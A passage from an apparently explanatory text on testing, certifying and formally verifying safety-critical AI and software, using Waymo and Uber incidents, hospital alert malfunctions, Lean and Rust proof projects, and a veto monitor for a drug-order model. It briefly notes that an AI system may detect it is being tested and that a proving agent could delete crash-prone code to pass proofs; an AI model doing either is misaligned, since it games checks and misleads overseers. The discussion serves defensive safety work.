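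1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and describes the disturbances that the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens.
2. For each test image, a program creates many randomly disturbed copies and records the highest confidence that the network gives to a wrong answer on each copy.
3. The program checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error.
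4. It averages this probability over many images and adds a safety margin. The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

The certificate covers random disturbances of the stated kinds, but not deliberate attacks, unfamiliar inputs or changes in the environment after certification. The test also uses only images that the network classifies correctly before they are disturbed, so a camera system that overlooks 1% of pedestrians in undisturbed pictures could still pass.

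The fitted curve lets the program estimate failure rates too low to observe. In tests on small aircraft-collision networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. That is encouraging for common errors but poor evidence about errors with a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, because those estimates depend on the far end of the curve. When the researchers added typing errors to the input of language models, the scores often did not follow a normal distribution, so the method couldn't provide a formal guarantee.

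Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system and a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, but report no measurements. The safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n samples is likely to fall below the true value. For a margin m and confidence 1 − a, it requires

n ≥ ln(1/a) / (2m<sup>2</sup>).

With m = 10<sup>−9</sup> and 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure bound needs only 4.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> runs for the same limit and confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but at this limit it makes the certificate unobtainable.

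They took the figure from aviation, which they present as proof that complex systems can meet measurable safety limits. But as Bertolino and Strigini point out, the aviation software standard doesn't require an estimate of how likely the software is to fail. It prescribes how developers must write and check the software, which avoids the measurement problem that Butler and Finelli described.

The proposal's first step, requiring an authority to publish an acceptable failure rate before the tests, is more useful than its statistics because it prevents a developer from choosing a limit afterwards that the system happens to meet. A hospital could do this for the drug-order model without the fitted curve. It would set the limit at 1 in 1,000, draw 2,995 real orders at random from the ward where the model will be used, and have pharmacists judge every verdict.

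## Why test results weaken in open environments

Suppose the drug-order model gets all 2,995 orders from one ward right. The hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the model errs on fewer than 1 order in 1,000, if future orders resemble the tested ones. But orders change as new drugs arrive, the pharmacy revises its codes, and doctors adapt their habits to the model.

An open environment is a setting where nobody can list every possible situation in advance and the frequency of each situation changes. Dijkstra's multiplying circuit, by contrast, has a fixed set of 2<sup>54</sup> possible inputs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) compares device drivers, the programs that connect a computer to its hardware, with a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Engineers can usually verify a device driver against anything its surroundings might do, because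 its interface is well defined. For the car, they may not even be able to define all the variables. If they assume other road users could do anything at all, the verifier reports many crashes that would never happen.

### Situations that nobody listed

A test suite contains only situations that somebody thought of or recorded, so its results apply to real use only if it includes enough of the situations that arise there.

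On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor.

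Anyone who had watched a busy street for an afternoon could have added this situation to the list of cases to test. Staging it on a test track with a dummy and a bicycle would probably have revealed the fault. So would testing the metamorphic relation that changing an object's label must not erase its recorded path.

#### Estimating how often something new will turn up

Testers can estimate how often unlisted situations will occur without knowing what they are. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses only the number of types seen exactly once. If n is the number of logged encounters and N<sub>1</sub> the number of types that occur once, then

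P(the next encounter is of a new type) ≈ N<sub>1</sub> / n.

Suppose a robotaxi operator has logged 10,000 encounters, of which 120 are of a type seen only once. About 120/10,000, or 1.2%, of the next encounters will be of a new type. This is because exactly 120 of the logged encounters would each be of a new type to someone who had seen only the other 9,999.

The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent and that their frequencies stay the same. It also depends on how finely the operator sorts them into types. If "pedestrian at night" is a single type, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night doesn't count as new, and the estimate is too low to be useful.

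#### Why the share may fall slowly

More driving will reduce the 1.2%, but perhaps not by much. Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2018 that surprises on the road may have a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of very rare types together make up a substantial share of encounters. To see why this matters, suppose that rare situations make up 1% of all encounters in each of two cities, but one city has 100 rare types and the other has 100,000.

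| Encounters logged | Share still new with 100 rare types, each 1 in 10,000 | Share still new with 100,000 rare types, each 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 1.00% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 0.99% |
| 1 million | Practically 0 | 0.90% |

In the first city, the developer can find the rare situations by driving and fix whatever goes wrong. In the second, after a million encounters, the developer has dealt with only about a tenth of the rare situations, and most of those will not come up again for a long time.

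Real traffic presumably lies in between. If the frequency of the k-th most common type is proportional to 1/k<sup>2</sup>, the unseen share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of encounters. Reducing it from 1.2% to 0.12% then takes 100 times as many encounters, or a million instead of 10,000, and the next tenfold reduction takes 100 million.

Koopman's argument applies to developers who rely on finding surprises and fixing them one by one. It is weaker for a system that can handle many situations it has never encountered, as human drivers do. The 1.2% figure estimates the rate of surprises, and the failure rate could be far lower because a new situation isn't necessarily dangerous.

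#### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, had repeated trouble with construction zones in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

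On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt there. California barred the company from its freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

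A heavy tail of rare closure types would produce this sequence, because each repair would cover the closures seen so far and the next one would look a little different. A single weakness that no repair fully removed would also produce it. The published facts fit both explanations.

Testers could have looked for the problem beforehand by generating hundreds of closures in a simulator, some with only signs, some with only cones, and some with wide gaps between the cones. It would have been enough to check that adding a sign or a cone never makes the car more likely to enter the lane, without knowing the ideal manoeuvre in each case.

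Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. That breaks the assumption that runs are independent. Cars with the same software are in effect copies of one driver, so if one car mishandles an unusual closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too. *Science of Safe AI* notes that a whole fleet making the same unsafe choice does more harm than one bad driver.

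### Frequencies that shift

Even if the list of situations is complete, an overall failure rate holds only while the mix of situations stays the same. In the earlier illustration, the mix changed because the drug-order model moved from general wards, where it failed on 1 order in 10,000, to a kidney ward. The mix can also change while the model stays on the same wards. If a nearby kidney clinic closes and the share of high-dose orders for patients with weak kidneys rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50, the failure rate on the general wards rises to 1 in 1,000, even though the model is unchanged.

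Some shifts are predictable. A car tested in July will meet few school buses, so even a million miles without a violation would be little evidence of how it will behave in September, when the buses are running again.

The best protection is to test each type of order separately. If f<sub>i</sub> is the failure rate on type i and v<sub>i</sub> is that type's current share, the overall rate is

Σ v<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>.

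When the share of each type changes, the hospital can use the new shares without repeating the tests, as long as the failure rate within each type stays the same. This approach requires more tests at the start, because every type needs its own sample. For ten types, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 for each at 95% confidence takes 2,990 tests without a failure.

### People who react to the component

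The formula above assumes that the shares depend on the ward, not on the component. He and colleagues define the remaining risk more generally, as the average of f(x) over all situations x, where f(x) is 1 if the situation ends badly and 0 otherwise. The probability of each situation depends on the environment and the system. A car doesn't change the weather, but people who work with a system, or try to defeat it, change their behaviour in response.

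Suppose doctors write 2 overdoses among 1,000 orders a day and an automated checker misses 5% of the overdoses. On average, one overdose gets through every ten days. After a few months the doctors trust the checker, stop looking up limits and write 10 overdoses a day. The checker still misses only 5%, so it would pass the same test, but an overdose now gets through every other day.

A doctor who is sure that a patient needs 40 mg may get around a checker that blocks that dose by placing two orders of 20 mg. If the checker evaluates each order separately, it will approve both. *Science of Safe AI* advises designers to assume that users will make errors, game the system and use it in unintended ways.

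The opposite reaction is to ignore the component. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift described themselves as less vigilant than those who received fewer than 10, and overrode more alerts. The study relied partly on the nurses' own accounts at a single point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference. But if more alerts do make nurses less attentive, adding a correct alert can make all the other correct alerts less useful, and testing the alerts alone would not reveal this.

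Last year's orders can't show these reactions either, since doctors wrote them without the checker. The hospital would need to run a trial on a few wards and compare what doctors order before and after the checker is introduced. For reactions that a trial might miss, He and colleagues suggest assuming reasonable worst-case behaviour, within limits set by law and knowledge of the field. A tester following this advice would look for ways to get an overdose past the checker using permitted orders, such as splitting the dose across several of them.

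### Changes in the data that feed the component

Test results also depend on inputs keeping their meaning. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston where an input's meaning changed. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, can disturb the thyroid, so an alert reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had no thyroid test result from the past year.

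In November 2009, a drug's internal code in a hospital's record system changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated an alert that checked for code 40. At first this made no difference, because patients already on the drug kept the old code and new patients didn't qualify for the alert until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers noticed the problem in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration, and the team fixed it the next day. The team estimated that 9,774 of an expected 33,293 alerts had failed to appear, though one patient could account for several.

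The rule had not changed, and a stored test patient with code 40 would still have triggered the alert. To catch the fault with a test patient, a tester would have had to prescribe amiodarone to a new one through the live system and backdate the start by more than a year. A simpler check would have compared every code in the rules with the current drug list and flagged any that new prescriptions no longer used.

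The researchers then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared, and investigated three more malfunctions.

| What happened | Estimated effect | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone, apparently by mistake, added conditions on sex and smoking to a reminder about lead tests for two-year-olds | 176,708 alerts missing in 850 days | After any edit, rerun a fixed test patient for every rule, including those that nobody meant to change |
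| A software upgrade tidied up variable names in the code for reminders | 859,182 surplus alerts within days | Run all reminders on the same patients before and after the upgrade and compare |
| An outside service that classifies drugs restarted and reported that no drug was an antiplatelet, the class that includes aspirin | 69,592 surplus alerts in 19 days | Make the service return an empty list on purpose and see what the alert does |

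After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed alerts suggesting mammograms and cholesterol screening. Doctors complained about both unnecessary alerts almost at once. But no one reported the missing lead or thyroid alerts for more than two years, because people rarely notice an alert that doesn't appear. A hospital that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about unnecessary alerts, which are less dangerous than missing ones.

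Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital computing. Twenty-seven had seen such a malfunction, and about two thirds saw them every year. Eighteen blamed software upgrades, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only 9 had learned of any through ongoing testing. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users.

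The survey was small, and people with problems to report were more likely to answer, so it can't show how common the problem is. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), a larger analysis, found similar patterns across other organisations and record systems. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* still lists software releases as a cause, along with changes in medical guidance, hospital policy and the way staff work.

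### Correct parts that interact badly

Testers often check parts separately and assume that the whole system will work if each part does. This assumption was wrong for the upgrade in Boston and for a Waymo release in 2025.

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature had caused no known trouble with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped or slowed for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, when children may be crossing. The new prediction method may well have been better in general, and moving out of a bus's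 way is usually right.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knows of 12 police citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

Ordinary test driving could easily have missed this fault. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. The software release was in wide use for roughly nine weeks, or 18 million miles, with one citation per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a million-mile test drive would have had about a 51% chance of producing no citations. The true rate of violations was presumably higher, since some go uncited.

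A simulated school bus would have been a much cheaper test, provided the oracle (the pass/fail check) was right. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it stopped. The tester has to check that the car stays stopped until the bus has pulled in its stop arm, and has to run the whole driving system, because neither the old feature nor the new prediction method would fail if tested alone.

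#### The same symptom after the repair

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a human remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These findings are preliminary.

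The repaired software had stopped for the bus, so a simulation of the software alone would have counted this as a success. The failure was in the connection between the software and the person meant to make it safer. Waymo could have tested that connection by sending its assistants recorded scenes with known answers, mixed with real ones, and measuring how often they were wrong. Testers could also have given the car a false "No" to see whether a single mistaken click would override a stop arm in plain view.

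In November 2026, the regulator opened a review of whether the 2025 repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. Both statements can be true. Incidents like the one in January have a different cause from the fault the repair addressed.

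### Stating where the component may be used

Even if nobody can list every situation, the owner can state the conditions under which the test results are supposed to hold, called the operational domain. For the invented drug-order model, the domain might include only adult patients on general wards whose kidney value is less than two days old, and only drugs that were on the hospital's list on the day of the tests. Orders outside the domain go to a pharmacist. This rule prevents a new drug from entering unnoticed, as the varenicline spray did.

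Owners can also shrink the domain after a failure, often faster than they can repair the component. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company restricted its service the same day at times and places where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

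Restricting a component to stated conditions protects people only if someone can tell when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a control based on the weather wouldn't keep cars off a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day. Testers can put the component just outside its stated conditions and check that it stops or hands over control. The conditions can also become so narrow that the system is safe but of little use.

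#### Hazards without a fault

Older car safety standards deal mainly with failures, such as a broken sensor or a software crash. Nothing had failed in this sense at the flooded road. The sensors detected the water and the software worked as designed, but the design was inadequate. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when the intended function is inadequate, as it was here, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

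The standard divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting the domain. They look for unknown hazardous ones with methods like random simulation and long test drives, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The flooded road was probably a known scenario whose hazard the developers underestimated, since the cars could already detect deep water.

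Many developers keep catalogues of known scenarios, each with adjustable details such as speed, distance and light. Once a scenario such as a pedestrian outside a crosswalk is in the catalogue, it is hard to overlook again. But testing every scenario in the catalogue does not directly measure how many are missing from it. The Good-Turing estimate can help predict how often new scenarios will occur, but not how many of them will be hazardous.

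#### Putting probabilities on the domain

A catalogue also doesn't record how common each scenario is. Wiesbrock proposes adding this information to an ontology, a structured description of the things in a domain, their properties and their relations. This is difficult because ten properties with three values each have 59,049 combinations, and nobody can estimate a probability for each one.

In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller states only how often each value occurs overall and describes how properties influence one another, for example that summer days tend to be warmer. Algorithms then calculate the probability of each combination of values. Testers can use these probabilities to draw representative test cases, work out how many they need, and reweight old test results for a new setting. The paper applies the method to driverless trains.

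The description of influences needs to include how often they occur together, because this can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose it rains during 20% of driving and is dark during 40%. If rain and darkness are unrelated, 8% of driving takes place on rainy nights, but if they are related, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. A system that fails in 1 in 100 encounters on rainy nights and never otherwise could therefore have an overall failure rate anywhere from zero to 1 in 500.

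With this method, testers can write down an operational profile that others can inspect and dispute, which is better than leaving it unstated. However, the method assigns no probability to anything missing from the ontology, and its figures go out of date when the world changes. If an operator estimates from its log that 1.2% of encounters will be of a new type, it should exclude that share before drawing conclusions about the other 98.8%.

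### What a large fleet can show

Real operation has an advantage over any test because it includes the situations that nobody listed, at their true frequencies. Waymo's safety researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared the crash rates of the company's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse.

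No test track could supply this kind of evidence. It is strong because the difference is large and the comparison group drove on similar streets. Comparison with human drivers also helps in judging single failures. Of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, five were ordinary passenger cars. Waymo also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall.

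The comparison comes from the company and rests on a small number of serious crashes. Under the RAND estimate, a claim about deaths would require nearly five times as many miles. The comparison covered surface streets, so California can't use it to judge whether the cars are safe near freeway construction. It also ended seven months before the release that caused the school-bus fault, and the 2025 recall shows that one update can change how a car behaves in a situation it used to handle. Finally, a crash count leaves out violations that happened to hurt nobody, including all 12 school-bus citations.

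Evidence from operation also arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk. In the school-bus case, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known violation on 22 September, about a week after the release went into wide use. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly another 16 million miles before the last car was repaired.

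## Adding proof and run-time checks, and deciding on release

In the illustration, the hospital has now tested its drug-order model on ordinary, dangerous and hostile orders, but it still doesn't know what the model will do with an order unlike any of these. A machine-checked proof can cover inputs that nobody tried. A run-time monitor, a simpler check that watches the component in use and can block or replace its output, can stop some wrong verdicts that tests and proofs missed. Neither helps with a requirement that nobody wrote down, so somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for release.

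### What a proof covers

The older, rule-based checker blocks an order if A and (B or C) is true, where A is a dose above 20 mg, B is weak kidneys and C is an interacting drug. We can prove that it blocks every high dose for a patient with weak kidneys. If A and B are true, then "B or C" is true, so the whole condition is true and the checker blocks the order. This proof covers every such order because it doesn't depend on the exact dose or on which other drugs the patient takes.

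A proof checker can confirm that each step of a proof follows logically. But the result is about a formal statement and a formal model of the program. It may not hold on the ward if the statement isn't what people meant, if the running code differs from the model, or if the trusted base (everything the proof assumes is correct) has a fault.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a proved program. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. According to one of the main theorems, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

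*decompress(compress(data)) = data.*

The tester removed the theorems and documentation in case they discouraged the Claude agent that would attack the code. Sixteen fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory faults in the proved code, but they found two faults elsewhere.

One bug was in the archive reader, for which nobody had written any theorems. A 156-byte file can specify that its contents take up several exabytes. The program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

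The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. It calculated that sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero after 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. With n = 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could write past the end of them. The developers could have prevented the archive fault by proving a limit on the memory that the archive reader requests. No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed the runtime fault, because all of them assume that the runtime works.

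#### When the code differs from the model

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the mathematical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The company's researchers used both results to derive a contradiction, and from that a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

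The false proof relied on an option that trusts compiled code, so this wasn't one of the kernel bugs described earlier. Lean listed the option as an extra axiom, which a careful reader would have noticed. The fault matters more for ordinary programs, because a programmer could have proved a program correct using the mathematical definition and then shipped compiled code that behaved differently.

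#### When the statement is too narrow

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, reused fuzz harnesses, which are small programs that developers write to feed random data into a library. This avoided the need to write a new specification for each library. Claude proved that each harness does not crash on any input smaller than 64 MB, and found hundreds of bugs in the process.

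Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that a harness uses a library in only one way. In their invented example, a library hands out a 64-byte file in pieces, and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. Only 24 bytes remain at the second request, but the library wrongly compares the request with the full 64, so it copies 40 bytes and runs 16 bytes past the end. If the harness reads only once, the proof is correct but misses this bug.

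Their remedy is a harness that goes through every permitted sequence of calls. They have written these harnesses for 29 libraries and published them as challenges, because proofs about arbitrarily long sequences are harder. Until someone completes those proofs, a user of a "verified" library should find out which uses the theorem covers.

The word "verified" has already caused a public dispute. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes formal verification. Symbolic Software also complains that Cryspen rejected its fixes and accused it of bad faith, though this is only one side's account. A buyer can avoid relying on either side by asking for a list of the functions that each theorem covers.

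### Rust's standard library

Rust is a programming language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. Programmers can mark code "unsafe" to do things that the compiler can't check. The standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses, has about 7,500 unsafe functions. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest, with cash rewards, to prove that the library's functions don't cause certain memory errors.

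In 16 months, contributors wrote 725 proofs by hand for the main tool, Kani, but progress slowed after about 11 months. The team therefore built a program that writes the set-up for each proof automatically. A unit test might call a function with the numbers 5 and 3, but the generated set-up calls it with symbols that stand for all possible values, and Kani explores every path the function can take.

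The library has 33,955 functions. The program generated set-ups for 16,748 of them, and 11,970 of those passed, about 35% of the library. Only 989 functions, some of them checked by hand, passed against a written contract that states what the function requires and guarantees. The results are hardest to interpret for the 622 unsafe functions that passed without a contract. Either they are harmless in the respects that Kani checks, or Kani doesn't check whatever makes them dangerous.

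The campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. It did lead to corrections of wrong safety comments, missing "unsafe" labels on functions, and documentation that misdescribed when a function stops with an error. These corrections matter because programmers rely on the comments to use unsafe functions properly. The team also found wrong results in some functions that process several numbers at once, but by randomised testing, not proof.

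Cook and colleagues take the absence of new vulnerabilities as a sign that Rust's existing tests work well. That is plausible, but simple functions are the easiest to prove and probably the least likely to contain a serious bug. The tool skipped 9,635 functions because they work with many types of data. The two challenges about concurrency have no accepted proofs yet, and Kani doesn't detect data races, in which two tasks use the same memory at once without coordination. The proofs also don't show that a function ever finishes, so they would miss a deadlock like Remote Agent's.

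### The falling cost of proof

Building the seL4 kernel took about two person-years, and verifying it took about twenty. Donaldson reports that when the team added one feature, it needed about a person-year to update the proofs. Few companies would accept such a delay for each update.

He thinks the AI models of late 2025 changed this. With their help, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. Language models are also becoming good at repairing proofs after the code changes, which could make it practical to verify every release. The proofs in Anthropic's project are typically about 600,000 lines each, far more than anyone would want to review by hand.

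Donaldson doubts that AI will do as much for model checking, because AI can't reduce the number of states a program can reach. It also can't make the checker detect a mistake in the specification. An AI agent that is allowed to edit the program as well as prove it could make the proof easy by removing any code that might crash. Anthropic's pipeline penalised changes to the libraries, and logged and audited every change.

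If a vendor can produce a new proof overnight, the hospital should spend more of its money on having pharmacists read the statement that the proof establishes.

### Proofs about learned components

A verifier can check a neural network by calculating with ranges of numbers, since the network has no rule such as "A and (B or C)" to reason about. Suppose an artificial neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output then lies between 1.2 and 1.8 for every such input. The verifier carries these ranges through the network, layer by layer. If every value in the final range is acceptable, the property holds.

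The ranges are often too wide. If a neuron subtracts a from a copy of a, the true result is always 0, but the simple calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Verifiers use tighter calculations and split the inputs into smaller ranges, but splitting can make the number of cases grow exponentially.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly comparison of these tools. A long-standing benchmark is a set of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. One property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For image classifiers with millions of parameters, the usual property is much narrower. It requires that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture alter the label,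 so each picture needs its own proof.

If the hospital's component were a small network that received the dose, the kidney value and the drug interactions as numbers, a verifier might prove the dose rule for the whole range of inputs. A language model that reads typed orders is harder to verify, partly because it is far larger. The orders that mean "40 mg a day for a patient with weak kidneys" also don't form a range of numbers, so nobody can precisely state the property to be proved without first defining what every possible sentence means.

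Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by proving something else. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a tool that extracted a network's method for adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code, and proved the code correct for all numbers. He calls this a toy example. Donaldson's Keystone project aims to verify the software that runs language models. Its specification is the exact calculation that turns the model's parameters and the preceding text into the next word. Even a complete proof would show only that the computer runs the model correctly, and the model could still give dangerous answers.

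### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI to provide such guarantees for their systems' effects on the world. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure, conditions change, and a system may detect that it is being tested.

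The world model can range from a trained simulator that nobody understands to a causal model that experts have fully audited or a model derived from the laws of physics. People are too complex to model exactly, so the paper suggests listing a range of things they might do and proving safety for all of them.

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, while harm happens in a world that we can't model well enough. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so nobody will soon prove what a new virus does to a person. Even with a good model, the prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to check that the proof describes the machine in front of them.

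Dickson also points to the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification on the landing software. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

#### The answers to the objection

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex. Every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, they reply, and a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least

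(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

With ε = 1 in a million, this gives 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps, which a system acting once a second would complete in under 12 days. Someone also has to establish ε by comparing the model with the world, which brings back the statistical problems the proof was meant to avoid.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan. The system's own model may also be impossible for people to inspect.

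Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, gives a better answer in the replies to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers can design new systems so that proofs are feasible, instead of having to verify arbitrary ones. His priority is infrastructure that AI can't break into, such as software without security holes and hardware that protects its keys. One critic answers that proving your own program secure is very different from proving that it won't harm anything else, which would require describing every unknown bug in every server the program might contact.

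A reader also complained that Dickson attacks an exaggerated version of the proposals, and pointed out that proving a DNA synthesiser refuses a fixed list of pathogens doesn't require a simulated human body. But such a list is a much weaker specification than "no harmful DNA", because it wouldn't include new pathogens.

Both sides predicted some of what followed. Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and progress has confirmed this. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected modelling to remain the obstacle. The large projects of 2026 are about software, which is consistent with that expectation. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on making AI itself safe.

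Dalrymple's own programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, has moved in the same direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggests a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on proof tools, with cybersecurity as their first application. The stated reasons are politics and the speed of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that world models are impossible.

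Dickson's objection is decisive for the hospital on one point, because the hospital can prove what the checker does with a kidney value of 52 but not that the number reflects the patient's actual kidney function.

### A monitor that can veto

Since nobody can prove the drug-order model correct, the hospital can limit the harm from its mistakes. In a Simplex architecture, a complex component proposes an action and a simple, thoroughly checked one can overrule it. For the invented drug-order model, this could work as follows:

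1. The doctor types the order and also enters the daily dose in a separate number field.
2. The model reads the order and proposes "approve" or "block".
3. The monitor takes the dose from the number field, and the kidney clearance and drug list from the patient's record. It doesn't use anything that the model extracted from the text.
4. If the model proposes "approve" but the dose is above 20 mg and the patient has either a clearance below 60 or an interacting drug, the monitor vetoes the approval and sends the order to a pharmacist.
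5. If a value is missing or out of date, or the model doesn't answer within five seconds, the order also goes to a pharmacist.

The monitor can never turn a block into an approval. Whatever the model does, no order gets automatic approval if its recorded values break the rule.

The monitor is small enough to test in full. Its inputs are a dose (1,000 possible values), a kidney value (150), and "yes" or "no" for an interacting drug, and any of these may be missing. The model may approve, block or return no answer. That gives 1,001 × 151 × 3 × 3 = 1,360,359 cases, which a computer can try in about two seconds. The tester has to check separately that the monitor receives the right values and that no approval can bypass it.

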